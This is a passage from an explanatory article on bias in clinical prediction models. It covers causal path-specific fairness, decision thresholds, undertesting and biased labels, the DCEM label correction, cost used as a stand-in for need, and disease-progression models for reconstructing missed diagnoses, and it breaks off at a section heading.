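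The estimate also requires that no unrecorded factor affects both *V* and *W*. Undiagnosed lung disease, for example, would affect both by lowering oxygen and raising the breathing rate. The researchers prove that the effect is not identified if such a factor exists. Leaving *W* out of the analysis is no safer. When they omitted it, as some earlier work had, the estimated disparity through oxygen readings could grow or even change direction.

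### What a threshold adds

Hospitals often turn a predicted risk into a yes/no decision, which can enlarge a difference between groups. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that used to hire 49% of the women and 51% of the men who applied. An accurate model scores every woman 49% and every man 51%. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 50%, it will hire all the men and none of the women.

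To measure this, they define the margin complement as the decision, coded 1 or 0, minus the score. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example flags patients with a predicted risk of death of 25% or more. A severe case in group B has a risk of 28%, so the hospital flags the patient and the margin complement is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. A severe case in group A has a risk of 22%, so the hospital does not flag the patient and the margin complement is 0 − 0.22 = −0.22. The hospital flags half of group B and nobody in group A. Of this 50-point gap, 3.5 points come from the difference in mortality and 46.5 from the threshold.

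Plecko and Bareinboim prove that the same division works along each path:

effect on the decision = effect on the true outcome + effect on the margin complement

This holds if the standard fairness model is correct and the score is the best possible estimate of risk. A real score adds its own errors.

The researchers' clinical example uses MIMIC-IV to choose the half of intensive-care patients who most need close monitoring. The label was death in hospital or a stay of more than ten days. Along the direct path, African-American patients were less likely to be chosen than white patients with the same records. The researchers report that the indirect and spurious paths made African-American patients more likely to be chosen. The selection threshold strengthened the effect along all three paths, and a small number of patients accounted for much of the increase in the direct effect.

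The direct effect is not necessarily unfair. African-American patients in the same database also had lower mortality than expected from their records, so they may have needed less monitoring. But the label includes long stays, which depend on care as well as illness. If the hospital discharged one group's patients too soon, the model would predict that they needed less attention.

The same paper proposes rules for what a decision-maker may do with each path. They draw on business necessity, a principle in American discrimination law that lets an employer use a factor that disadvantages one group if the job requires it. If a path is not necessary, neither the score nor the threshold may transmit any effect along it. Under weak necessity, the score may reflect the existing difference in the outcome, but the threshold may not add to it. Under strong necessity, the threshold may add to that difference.

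### Training a model with the paths constrained

Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, turned these ideas into a procedure for building clinical models. They treat the whole clinical record, including diagnoses, drugs and test results, as mediators. The confounders are other demographic characteristics, earlier illnesses where known, and the number of visits per year, which stands in for access to care and trust in it. The procedure has five steps:

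1. Choose the disease to predict and a protected attribute with a documented disparity, and calculate how often each patient used health services.
2. Estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the attribute on the recorded diagnosis.
3. Train an ordinary model, turn its probabilities into yes/no predictions, and estimate the same effects on those.
4. Choose which effects to reduce, using both sets of estimates and published research on the disease.
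5. Train corrected models and compare their accuracy and their effects.

One correction adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ × size of the chosen effects

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Another correction, causally fair resampling, adjusts the distributions of the attribute and the mediators to close the unfair path, then averages the predictions over them. The researchers also tried simpler methods, such as deleting race and gender or keeping only the features that differ least between the groups.

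They tested four tasks. Three used the records of a New York medical centre with about 5.3 million patients. Two of these compared men with women, for heart attack and lupus, and the third compared Black with white patients, for type 2 diabetes. The fourth task used Medicaid data to predict schizophrenia after a first diagnosis of psychosis, again comparing Black with white patients. The table gives effects in percentage points, and a positive direct effect means that being male or Black makes a diagnosis more likely.

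| Task | Version | AUROC | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Recorded diagnoses | – | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| | Ordinary model | 0.812 | 7.3 | 15.3 | −0.5 |
| | Resampling | 0.808 | 0.7 | 10.7 | −0.2 |
| | Least gender-linked features | 0.695 | −0.6 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Lupus | Recorded diagnoses | – | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Ordinary model | 0.625 | −3.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
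| | Race and gender deleted | 0.726 | −8.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| | Least gender-linked features | 0.680 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Diabetes | Recorded diagnoses | – | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | Ordinary model | 0.723 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| | Penalty on all three effects | 0.689 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Schizophrenia | Recorded diagnoses | – | 1.8 | 1.7 | −1.6 |
| | Ordinary model | 0.759 | 12.0 | 1.5 | −6.9 |
| | Features chosen for accuracy and balance | 0.758 | −0.4 | 4.0 | −6.3 |
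| | Least race-linked features | 0.698 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −4.2 |

For heart attack and schizophrenia, some corrections made the direct effect indistinguishable from zero and hardly changed the AUROC. Reducing the indirect effect lowered the AUROC much more. The heart-attack model's AUROC fell by 0.117 before that effect came down to 2.7 points, presumably because the clinical record that carries the effect also predicts the disease. No method did best on every task, and simple feature selection sometimes beat the causal methods.

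Penalising only the indirect effect could also increase the direct effect, which rose from 12.0 to 17.7 points when the researchers did this in the schizophrenia model.

The ordinary models appear to greatly amplify the bias in the records, but part of the increase probably comes from the threshold. All four diagnoses are at least fairly uncommon in these cohorts, so their recorded rates cannot differ between groups by many points. Kashyap and colleagues set the threshold to balance sensitivity against specificity. When a disease is rare, such a threshold flags many more patients than will develop it, so the flagged rates can differ by more points, as in the hiring example. They did not use the margin complement to separate the threshold's contribution from the rest of the increase.

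A model that never receives a patient's gender gives the same prediction to a man and a woman whose other data are identical, so the direct effect of gender on its predictions must be zero. Yet the estimate for the lupus model without race and gender is −8.9 points, with a confidence interval of −9.4 to −7.7. The likely cause is that the researchers kept only the features that best predicted the outcome, because estimates from hundreds of mediators are unreliable. Any influence of gender through the discarded features then counts as direct.

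In simulations with known effects, the average error in the indirect effect was 53% of its true size with 750 mediators and 100,000 patients. Keeping only the best fifth of the features reduced the error to 18%, but with 1,250 mediators the same step raised it from 30% to 93%. Differences of a few points between corrected models may therefore reflect only estimation error.

The direction of the indirect effects is also uncertain. The paper's formula gives them the opposite sign from the one needed to match its totals, and its explanations agree with the formula for some diseases and with the totals for others. For diabetes, the paper concludes that records typical of white patients raise the predicted risk, but its totals imply that records typical of Black patients do. Anyone correcting the model would need to know which is true.

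### Who decides that a path is unfair?

The data can at best give the size of an effect. People have to decide whether the effect is acceptable, and their choice determines what kind of fairness the model achieves. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes the two extremes. If no path is acceptable, the corrected model gives both groups about the same average prediction. If every path except the direct one is acceptable, a given prediction means nearly the same risk in both groups. In the paper's experiment, removing every effect produced the smallest gap between groups in average predictions but the largest gap in the risk that a given prediction represented.

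Kashyap and colleagues made this choice themselves for the four clinical tasks. In schizophrenia, for instance, they gave priority to the direct effect because earlier studies had found that clinicians overdiagnose it in Black patients. That reason is sensible, but published research covers some disparities much better than others. The researchers say that choosing a model for actual use would require clinical experts, but their procedure gives no role to the patients whose predictions would change.

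Classifying a variable as a confounder or a mediator is also a decision about fairness. The pipeline counts visits as a confounder, so it assigns differences in access to the spurious effect. But if racism or distrust keeps some patients away from doctors, race affects the number of visits, and visits should be a mediator. The pipeline then splits the path through care between the spurious and indirect effects, and a developer who removes only the indirect effect will not remove the part due to unequal access. Other changes to the causal graph can also alter the estimates. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Rahmani, 2026) reports that, in an audit of heart-failure data, replacing the original graph with one inferred by an algorithm changed the estimated mediated effect by 1.2 percentage points.

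### When need and neglect share a mediator

A clinical record reflects both how ill patients were and how well doctors looked after them. Suppose that 60% of group B's cases in the two-group example are severe, instead of 50%, and that the group still receives less care. Its mortality rises to 20.6%, 5.35 percentage points above group A's.

| Group B's patients have | Mortality |
|---|---|
| Their own severity and their own care | 20.6% |
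| Their own severity and group A's care | 16.6% |
| Group A's severity and group A's care | 15.25% |

Unequal care accounts for 4 percentage points of the gap and severity for 1.35. If both are mediators, the indirect effect includes all 5.35 points. Removing that whole effect would make the model predict 15.25% mortality for group B, although 16.6% would die even with equal care. The model would therefore underestimate the needs of the group it was meant to help.

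*Causal Fairness Analysis* recommends splitting an effect when some of its variables are acceptable and others are not. An analyst can do this here if the records measure severity and care separately, but many entries mix the two. A diagnosis requires both a disease and a doctor who looked for it, and a long list of prescriptions can indicate serious illness or attentive care. With only such entries, an analyst cannot tell how much of the gap comes from care rather than illness. Blocking only the path through testing is a narrower aim, but it also requires a way to tell a missed disease from an absent one.

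Even a perfect measure of severity would not settle how much of a group difference to remove, because patients may be severely ill as a result of earlier neglect. Whether the arrow from group to severity represents need or neglect depends on the decision being made. A doctor in intensive care has to treat the illness patients arrive with, so a model that ignored the part due to poor primary care would put them at risk. A health ministry deciding where to open clinics would want to know how much of the severity was due to poor primary care.

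## What happens when patients who were not tested are recorded as healthy?

Most training data don't distinguish between a disease that nobody looked for and one that was absent. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that having clinicians review thousands of charts is too expensive, so researchers often take the label from a laboratory result and label untested patients negative. Some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, require a laboratory test, so they count an untested patient as free of it.

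Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 who are ill. The test is accurate, but doctors test 80% of the ill people in one group and 50% in the other.

| | Well-tested group | Undertested group |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recorded as ill | 160 (16%) | 100 (10%) |
| Ill but recorded as healthy | 40 | 100 |
| True cases divided by recorded cases | 1.25 | 2.0 |

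A model that includes group membership will predict a lower risk for the undertested group. Checked against the records, its observed-to-expected ratio will be 1 in both groups, because the records contain the same faulty labels used to train it. Checked against true illness, the ratio is 2.0 in the undertested group and 1.25 in the other. In one simulation in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), a model trained on recorded diagnoses without correction had a ratio of 1.33 in the underserved group and 1.00 in the other. Removing group membership from the model does not recover the missing cases. In the example, it gives everyone the average recorded risk of 13%, when the true risk is 20%.

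Less treatment makes a group look sicker and less testing makes it look healthier, so a group that gets too little of both may look normal. If poor treatment raised the number of ill people in the undertested group from 200 to 320, doctors who tested half of those ill people would find 160, and the recorded rate of illness would be 16% in both groups.

The error can also grow from one model to the next. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, it will test fewer people in the undertested group, miss more of their illness and train its next model on less accurate labels.

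### When missed cases change the ranking

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use the term "disparate censorship" for a difference in overall testing rates between two groups. Such a difference can be appropriate, since a healthier group needs fewer tests. Undertesting means that patients in one group are less likely to be tested than patients in another group who have the same risk. It can occur even when the overall rates match, for instance if one group is sicker but doctors test both equally often.

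The researchers asked when undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than the other's. They compared the AUROC within each group and the chance that an ill patient from one group ranks above a healthy patient from the other. In their simulations, ten features fully determined who was ill, so a model trained on correct labels could have ranked everyone correctly.

If the two groups have the same mix of features and the same risks, undertesting one of them creates no gap, because the model cannot distinguish the groups. This agrees with the imaging experiment in which Jones and Glocker relabelled sick patients as healthy. If one group is sicker on average, undertesting that group widens the gap, because that group has most of the cases. Undertesting the healthier group had little effect. The difference in AUROC stayed at or below 0.01 even when doctors missed nearly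 all of that group's cases.

A gap can also appear when the same features indicate different risks in the two groups. For example, women's heart attacks may have different symptoms from men's. If doctors always test the highest-risk patients in each group first, they miss only the least obvious cases, which doesn't change how the model ranks patients within the group. But if they test women based on symptoms typical of men, they will miss some of the highest-risk women, and the model will learn to rank those women low.

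These results concern only ranking. In the example above, a model could rank the undertested group perfectly and still estimate each member's risk at half its true value. An error of that size would put a child with a 3% risk of urinary tract infection below UTICalc's 2% threshold.

### Testing in two emergency departments

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied 336,824 emergency visits at a Boston hospital and 541,310 at the University of Michigan's hospital in Ann Arbor. In the raw Boston data, 69.6% of visits by white patients included a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of visits by Black patients. But the white patients were older, with a median age of 55 compared with 46 for Black patients, and nurses had assessed them as slightly more urgent.

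The researchers therefore paired each Black patient's visit with a visit by a white patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency on arrival). They dropped visits without an exact match, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. The table shows white patients' testing rate minus Black patients' rate in the matched visits.

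| Test | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Matching removed most of the raw gap in blood count testing and reversed the gap in troponin testing. For three other tests, no difference was statistically significant at both hospitals. *Accounting for bias in medical data* (2024), a University of Michigan press release, reports testing rates up to 4.5% higher for white patients, but the largest such gap in the paper's main matched results is 2.0 points.

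Chance is an unlikely explanation because two hospitals in different states had similar results. A biased triage score could have hidden part of the difference, but the results were similar when the researchers matched visits without it. Hospital admission explains some of the gap, since doctors admitted 37.7% of white patients and 35.0% of Black patients in the matched Boston visits. But admission is also a decision about care, so the difference in admission rates may be part of the inequality.

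The study cannot show whether Black patients had too few tests or white patients had too many. If the additional tests were unnecessary and found nothing, the labels would be the same without them. Even if Black patients had too few tests, the effect would be modest. In Boston, 10.3% of white patients' matched visits included a blood culture, compared with 9.5% of Black patients', a relative difference of about 8%. If doctors missed infections in the same proportion, the recorded infection rate for Black patients would be about 8% too low relative to the rate for white patients, compared with 37.5% in the example at the start of this section.

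### Correcting the labels with DCEM

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction called Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). It assumes this causal graph:

- features → illness
- features → testing ← group
- illness → label ← testing

The label is positive only if a patient is ill and a doctor tested for the illness. In the graph, group membership affects who gets tested but has no arrow to illness, so patients with the same features are equally likely to be ill regardless of group. The graph also has no unrecorded factors that affect both testing and illness.

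If the graph is right, there is a simpler remedy, which is to train only on tested patients. Among people with the same features, the tested and the untested are then equally likely to be ill, so

P(illness | features) = P(label | features, tested) = P(label | features, do(testing))

The probability that a patient would test positive if tested is a counterfactual risk, with the test as the specified care. Training a model only on tested patients can estimate this risk, but it discards the data on everyone else. It also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, and this fails if doctors test only people with clear symptoms. Inverse-probability weighting also requires positivity.

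DCEM uses everybody. It treats true illness as a latent variable, one that the records do not contain and the method must infer, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a first model of illness on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model that estimates each patient's chance of being tested, *t*, from features and group. This model then stays fixed.
3. In the expectation step, give every patient a provisional label *Q*. For a tested patient *Q* is the test result. For an untested patient it is the illness model's current probability.
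4. In the maximisation step, retrain the illness model on all patients with the provisional labels and a correction for testing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions stop changing.

If *p* is the predicted probability of illness and *L* is the usual penalty for a poor prediction, the maximisation step minimises the sum over patients of

*L*(*Q*, *p*) + *Q* × *L*(label, *p* × *t*)

The first term keeps the prediction close to the provisional label. In the second, *p* × *t* is the chance that the records would show the patient as ill. The records always show an untested patient as healthy, so this term lowers the prediction, and lowers it more when a test was more likely. For an untested patient with a provisional label of 40%, minimising the expression for that patient alone gives a prediction of 39% if the chance of testing was 10%, and 30% if it was 90%. Patients whom doctors seldom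 test therefore rise in the ranking relative to those they test often.

Under the causal graph, going untested is no evidence of good health once the features and group are known. The downward pull counteracts the bias in the recorded labels, but it distorts absolute risks. The formula also counts tested patients who are ill twice. If 20% of the tested patients with certain features are ill, training on those patients alone would pull the prediction towards 33%. Neither distortion matters much for ranking patients, which Chang and Wiens set out to improve. But a doctor who wanted a probability would have to recalibrate the model, which requires trustworthy labels.

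#### The simulation

Chang and Wiens first tested DCEM on simulated patients with two features, training it on 20,000 of them. In the main setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and one group had half the other's rate of illness but was twice as likely to be tested. The researchers varied how the features determined illness and reported the median result. They measured fairness by the ROC gap, which is the area between the two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of ill patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, at every threshold. A gap of zero means the model ranks patients equally well in both groups.

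DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model trained on the recorded labels. A model trained only on tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but its AUROC fell to 0.623 in the worst case, while DCEM's never fell below 0.768. DCEM also had the smallest median ROC gap, 0.030. The method with the next smallest gap, 0.034, had an AUROC of only 0.677.

DCEM's advantage depended on how many people doctors tested and which group they tested more often. No method removed much of the bias when doctors tested very few people, and training on tested patients was enough when they tested many. DCEM also no longer did better than the other corrections when doctors tested the sicker group more often, because the recorded labels then distort the ranking less.

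#### The sepsis task

The second experiment used real records of 5,301 white and Black patients from MIMIC-III. The models used 13 features to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis in the eight hours after a three-hour observation period. About 90% of these patients had received a blood culture, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded diagnoses as correct. They then invented testing policies based on a standard score for suspected sepsis, and for each policy they relabelled patients as healthy if they would not have been tested under it.

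When one group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other, DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the original diagnoses. The next best correction reached 0.593. According to the University of Michigan, a model trained on the altered labels without correction did worse than chance. Even 0.633 would be a poor score for a model in clinical use.

DCEM did less well on fairness. Its median ROC gap was 0.105, and three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps, the smallest being 0.070. One of those three, a model trained on a single group, had an AUROC of 0.342, so a small gap can mean that a model ranks patients in every group badly.

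Both tests also favour DCEM because the researchers generated the testing decisions from the causal graph that the method assumes. Real doctors see things the records omit, such as a patient's pallor or confusion, and order tests because of them. The simulated disparities were also much larger than the matched difference in blood cultures in Boston and Ann Arbor. The roughly 10% of sepsis patients without a culture were recorded as healthy in the labels treated as true, which is the error the method is meant to correct. Chang and Wiens acknowledge that the lack of true labels makes any such method hard to evaluate, and they call for prospective trials before anyone relies on one.

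### Patients who delay care or cannot afford it

A diagnosis can be missing because a doctor decided not to test or because the patient never saw a doctor. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied this in 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme that links volunteers' survey answers to their medical records. *Nature Health* published the study in 2026 under a new title. In the survey, 42.9% of participants reported trouble affording care in the previous year and 34.6% reported delaying it.

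In the 2024 version, the researchers checked whether 37 conditions that participants reported having were in their records. For 29 of the 37 (78%), the condition was missing more often from the records of people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. For example, 47% of the high blood pressure cases these people reported were missing from the records, compared with 41% among people with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

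These gaps are small compared with the amount missing for everyone. All of Us holds records only from participating clinics, so a diagnosis made elsewhere will not appear. People with poor access to care may also move between more clinics, so some of their missing diagnoses may be in another provider's files. The researchers treated participants' answers as correct, but participants can misremember or misunderstand what a doctor told them.

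Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. They used the records of 52,046 participants without a recorded diagnosis at the start. The table gives sensitivity, the share of new diagnoses that the model flagged in advance.

| Participants | Records only | With self-reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 66.4% | – |
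| Trouble affording care | 58.2% | 69.4% |
| Delayed care | 57.0% | Significantly higher |

Adding participants' own reports of their health to the model raised sensitivity by 11.2 percentage points for those who had trouble affording care, and the gap between them and people with standard care shrank greatly or disappeared. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of healthy people correctly left unflagged, also rose, so the model was not merely flagging more people. Giving the model a marker of who had standard care helped much less, because the marker could not replace the missing information about patients' illnesses.

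The size of the gain is uncertain. Only 0.6% of participants developed diabetes, roughly 310 people across all access groups, so 11.2 points corresponds to at most about 35 patients. The published 95% confidence interval for the 58.2% runs from 57.6% to 58.9%, but sampling error would give a margin of more than 5 points on either side even if all 310 cases had belonged to that one group. The improvement in AUROC was not statistically significant.

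Better features cannot correct errors in the label, which was a recorded diagnosis of diabetes that the researchers could not check. People who put off seeing a doctor are more likely to have undiagnosed diabetes, and the study counts these cases as healthy. Sensitivity among diagnosed patients does not show how many undiagnosed patients the model missed.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

In the best-known case of a misleading label, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) summarises their finding that the algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, but Black patients had more active chronic conditions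 than white patients with the same score. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them at a given level of illness. *Rooting Out AI’s Biases* (Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health) adds that Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more acute diabetes than white patients with the same score.

A label based on cost can also favour Black patients, as total cost did in the Medicaid study by Park and colleagues. Poor access lowers spending on routine care but can raise spending on crises, so an analyst cannot assume which effect will be larger.

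Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the 2019 analysis on synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released, covering 48,784 patient-years. They looked at patients around the 55th percentile of predicted cost, where the programme considered patients for enrolment. When the model did not include race, white patients at that score cost more than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made costs equal at a given score, so a developer who checked only costs would have concluded that the model was now fair. But the gap in chronic conditions widened, because race had helped the model predict more accurately how little would be spent on Black patients. In the colorectal cancer study described earlier, adding race improved calibration for both groups. Adding race can therefore help or harm, depending on what the label measures.

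### A causal test for a biased label

Mhasawade and colleagues use causal graphs to state when a substitute label can be trusted. They judge fairness by sufficiency, which requires patients with the same score to have the same outcome rate in every group. The condition the label must meet depends on whether it is an effect or a cause of the true outcome.

A test result or a bill is an effect of illness. Such a label is unbiased if group membership tells an analyst nothing more about the label once the true illness is known:

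P(label | illness, group) = P(label | illness)

In the example of the two groups of 1,000, an ill person has an 80% chance of a positive label in one group and a 50% chance in the other, so the label fails the test. In the graph, an arrow runs directly from group to label. Cost fails the test in the same way.

Sometimes the label is a cause of the outcome that matters, as when researchers use high blood pressure as a substitute for a later stroke. The roles are then reversed, and the label is unbiased if

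P(outcome | label, group) = P(outcome | label)

Unequal treatment can violate this condition. If doctors treat high blood pressure less well in one group, patients in that group will have more strokes than other patients with the same blood pressure reading, even if nurses measured it accurately.

When the label is an unbiased effect of illness, a model that violates sufficiency for the label also violates it for the illness. A model that satisfies sufficiency for the label may still violate it for the illness, because a noisy label can hide a real difference. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, a model trained on a biased label appeared fair when researchers tested it on that label and unfair when they tested it on the true outcome. Testing on either of two unbiased labels also revealed the unfairness, but the violation looked smaller with the noisier label.

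To use the criteria, an analyst needs at least one label known to be unbiased, but cannot identify one from the records alone. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic conditions as unbiased in the cost example, yet a condition enters the records only after a diagnosis. In All of Us, Black participants were less likely than white participants to have standard access to care, and people with poor access had more diagnoses missing. The count therefore probably understates illness in Black patients. If so, the true difference in health at a given score is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured in 2019, which strengthens their finding. But if the counts had been equal, the missing diagnoses could have hidden a real disparity.

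## Can missed illness be reconstructed from the course of a disease?

The corrections for missing tests described so far use one label per patient. Records covering several years provide more information if the disease is progressive, meaning that it only gets worse without treatment. A patient first diagnosed at a late stage must have gone through the early stage undiagnosed. An accurate negative test shows that the illness had not begun by that date, which limits how long doctors can have missed it. If patients from one group consistently arrive at a later stage than patients from another, researchers can use the difference to estimate how many people in the first group are ill but undiagnosed.

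Suppose that 10% of early cases progress to the late stage every six months. In the same period doctors test 10% of early cases in one group and 5% in another. If *t* is the chance of a test and *q* the chance of progressing,

share of cases found early = *t* / (*t* + *q* − *tq*)

This gives 53% of patients diagnosed before the late stage in the first group and 34% in the second. The stage at diagnosis therefore reveals the difference in testing, as long as the disease progresses equally fast in both groups.

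### How HIV researchers date an infection

Epidemiologists already use this reasoning for HIV, which gradually destroys a type of white blood cell called the CD4 cell. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, a review, describes a model in which the square root of a patient's CD4 count changes in a straight line after infection:

√CD4 = *a* + *b* × years since infection

The slope *b* is negative. If a patient starts with a count of 625 (square root 25) and the root falls by 1.5 a year, a first measured count of 361 (square root 19) implies that the infection went undiagnosed for four years. Both *a* and *b* vary from person to person, so a single count gives only a rough date of infection, but thousands of counts show how long diagnosis usually takes.

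Back-calculation applies the idea to a whole population by estimating the number of infections from the number and stage of new diagnoses. With this method, *HIV incidence in men who have sex with men* estimated that the average time to diagnosis in England and Wales fell from 4.0 to 3.2 years between 2001 and 2010. The share of infected men who did not know they had HIV fell from 37% to 22%.

These calculations depend on knowing how fast the disease progresses. *Estimating the potential to prevent locally acquired HIV infections*, a study of Amsterdam, estimated the speed from 19,788 people whose approximate date of infection was known because their blood tests had changed from negative to positive. It allowed the speed to vary with sex, age, region of origin and route of infection, and then estimated the delay in diagnosis for nine risk groups. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population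 in Belgium* assumed some of the delays: a median of ten years for people who already had AIDS at diagnosis, and three months for people with a recent infection.

Few other diseases have a start that anyone can date, so models of heart failure or kidney disease usually have to learn the speed of progression from the same records that unequal care has distorted.

### Three disparities in one model of severity

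Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, built a model of progressive disease that allows for three differences between groups:

- patients in one group may be more severely ill when they first receive care
- their disease may progress faster even while they receive care
- they may have fewer follow-up visits than equally ill patients in other groups

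The model infers severity from measurements and visits. In simplified form, it has three equations:

severity at time *t* = severity at first visit + speed × *t*

measurement = baseline + weight × severity + noise

log(visit rate) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × severity + *β*(group)

The model has a separate parameter for each disparity. Groups can differ in average severity at the first visit, in average speed of progression, and in *β*(group), which raises or lowers the number of visits at a given severity. The second equation is the same for every group, so the model assumes that a given severity produces the same measurements in everyone, apart from noise. Pulse oximeter readings would violate this assumption because they are too high in patients with dark skin.

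Chiang and colleagues prove that the model is identified. Severity has no natural unit, so the scale has to come from a reference group, whose severity at the first visit has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rest can then be worked out in four steps:

1. In the reference group, use the way measurements vary together at the first visit to find their weights. With three measurements, the square of the first weight is Cov(1, 2) × Cov(1, 3) / Cov(2, 3).
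2. Use another group's average measurements at the first visit to find its average severity on the same scale.
3. Use the changes between visits to find how fast each group's disease progresses.
4. Compare the number of visits with severity to find the effect of severity on visits, and the gap that remains between equally ill patients in different groups.

Chiang and colleagues also prove that a model that leaves out a disparity can give biased estimates of severity, including by underestimating how ill a disadvantaged group is. This happens because measurements are noisy, so a model combines each patient's measurements with what is typical of similar patients. Suppose two groups of equal size have average severities of 0 and 1 at the first visit, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each patient has a single measurement whose noise also has a standard deviation of 1. A model that accounts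 for the difference places each patient halfway between the measurement and the average for the patient's group. A model that treats everybody as one population pulls all its estimates towards the overall average of 0.5, so they average 0.78 instead of 1 for the sicker group and 0.22 instead of 0 for the healthier group.

Ignoring a difference in how fast the disease progresses has a similar effect, since the model pulls everyone's progression towards a common average. Differences in visit frequency also distort estimates of severity. Suppose each extra unit of severity doubles the number of visits. If one group makes half as many visits as equally ill patients elsewhere, then judged by visits alone, its patients will look one unit healthier than they are.

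The researchers fitted the model to the records of 2,942 patients with heart failure. It identified groups that faced each of the three disparities, and accounting for them changed which patients counted as high-risk. Nobody recorded the patients' true severity, so this change does not show that the new ranking is more accurate. A straight line also describes heart failure crudely, because patients can improve on treatment or deteriorate suddenly.

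The model's estimates also do not identify the causes of a disparity. Patients may arrive with severe disease because they could not get an appointment, or because their disease advanced before it caused symptoms. A group's disease may progress faster under care for biological reasons or because the care is worse.

*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) separates a patient's visits from the decision about what to measure at each visit. Both depend on the patient's health, so two groups that visit equally often can still have unequal records. The paper links visits, measurement decisions and test values through a hidden variable for each patient's frailty.

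### A hidden Markov model of missed diagnoses

Chiang and colleagues estimate how ill patients are. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, by Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, uses the course of the disease to correct a prediction model's training labels. It does this with a hidden Markov model, which describes movement between unrecorded states and assumes that the next state depends only on the present one.

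In each time period of the model, a patient is healthy, in an early stage of the disease or in a late stage. The record for that period has one of four values: a negative test, an early-stage diagnosis, a late-stage diagnosis or no test. Giving "no test" its own value avoids the usual mistake of counting untested patients as healthy. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) does the same in a model of breast cancer, and also allows for false-negative mammograms.

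The first part of the model is a transition matrix, which gives the chance of moving from one stage to another in a single period.

| Stage in one period | Healthy in the next | Early in the next | Late in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 − *h* | *h* | 0 |
| Early | 0 | 1 − *q* | *q* |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros mean that nobody recovers or skips the early stage. The chance of falling ill, *h*, can depend on the patient's features and group and can change over time, but the chance of progressing, *q*, is the same for everybody.

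The second part is a testing matrix, which gives the chance of each entry in the record for each true stage.

| True stage | Negative test | Early diagnosis | Late diagnosis | No test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | *t*₀ | 0 | 0 | 1 − *t*₀ |
| Early | 0 | *t*₁ | 0 | 1 − *t*₁ |
| Late | 0 | 0 | *t*₂ | 1 − *t*₂ |

The testing rates *t*₀ and *t*₁ differ between groups, but the late-stage rate *t*₂ is the same for all of them because the model assumes that severe symptoms lead to a diagnosis in any group. The zeros mean that tests are never wrong. Testing rates stay constant over time, and patients leave the model once diagnosed.

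A final set of probabilities covers the first period, when some patients may already have undiagnosed disease. A fixed share of these patients are in the late stage.

#### From a record to a hidden history

Many hidden histories can produce the same record. The likelihood of a record is therefore a sum over all of them:

P(record) = Σ P(history) × P(record | history)

A hypothetical patient has no test in two periods and is diagnosed with late-stage disease in the third. In each period, 1% of healthy people fall ill, 10% of early cases progress, and doctors test 1% of healthy people, 5% of early cases and 30% of late cases. Nobody starts in the late stage. The patient has three possible histories.

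| Stage in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Patients per 100,000 with this history and record | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, early, late | 27.9 | 39% |
| Early, early, late | 24.4 | 34% |
| Early, late, late | 20.0 | 28% |

The patient was probably already ill in the first period (61%). A recorded negative test from that period would rule out every history except the first.

Fitting the model means searching for the values of *h*, *q* and the testing rates that make the patients' records most probable. The standard forward algorithm calculates the probability of each record one period at a time, without listing every possible history. A second pass, backwards from the end of the record, estimates the stage each patient had reached in each period.

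#### Giving everyone the reference group's tests

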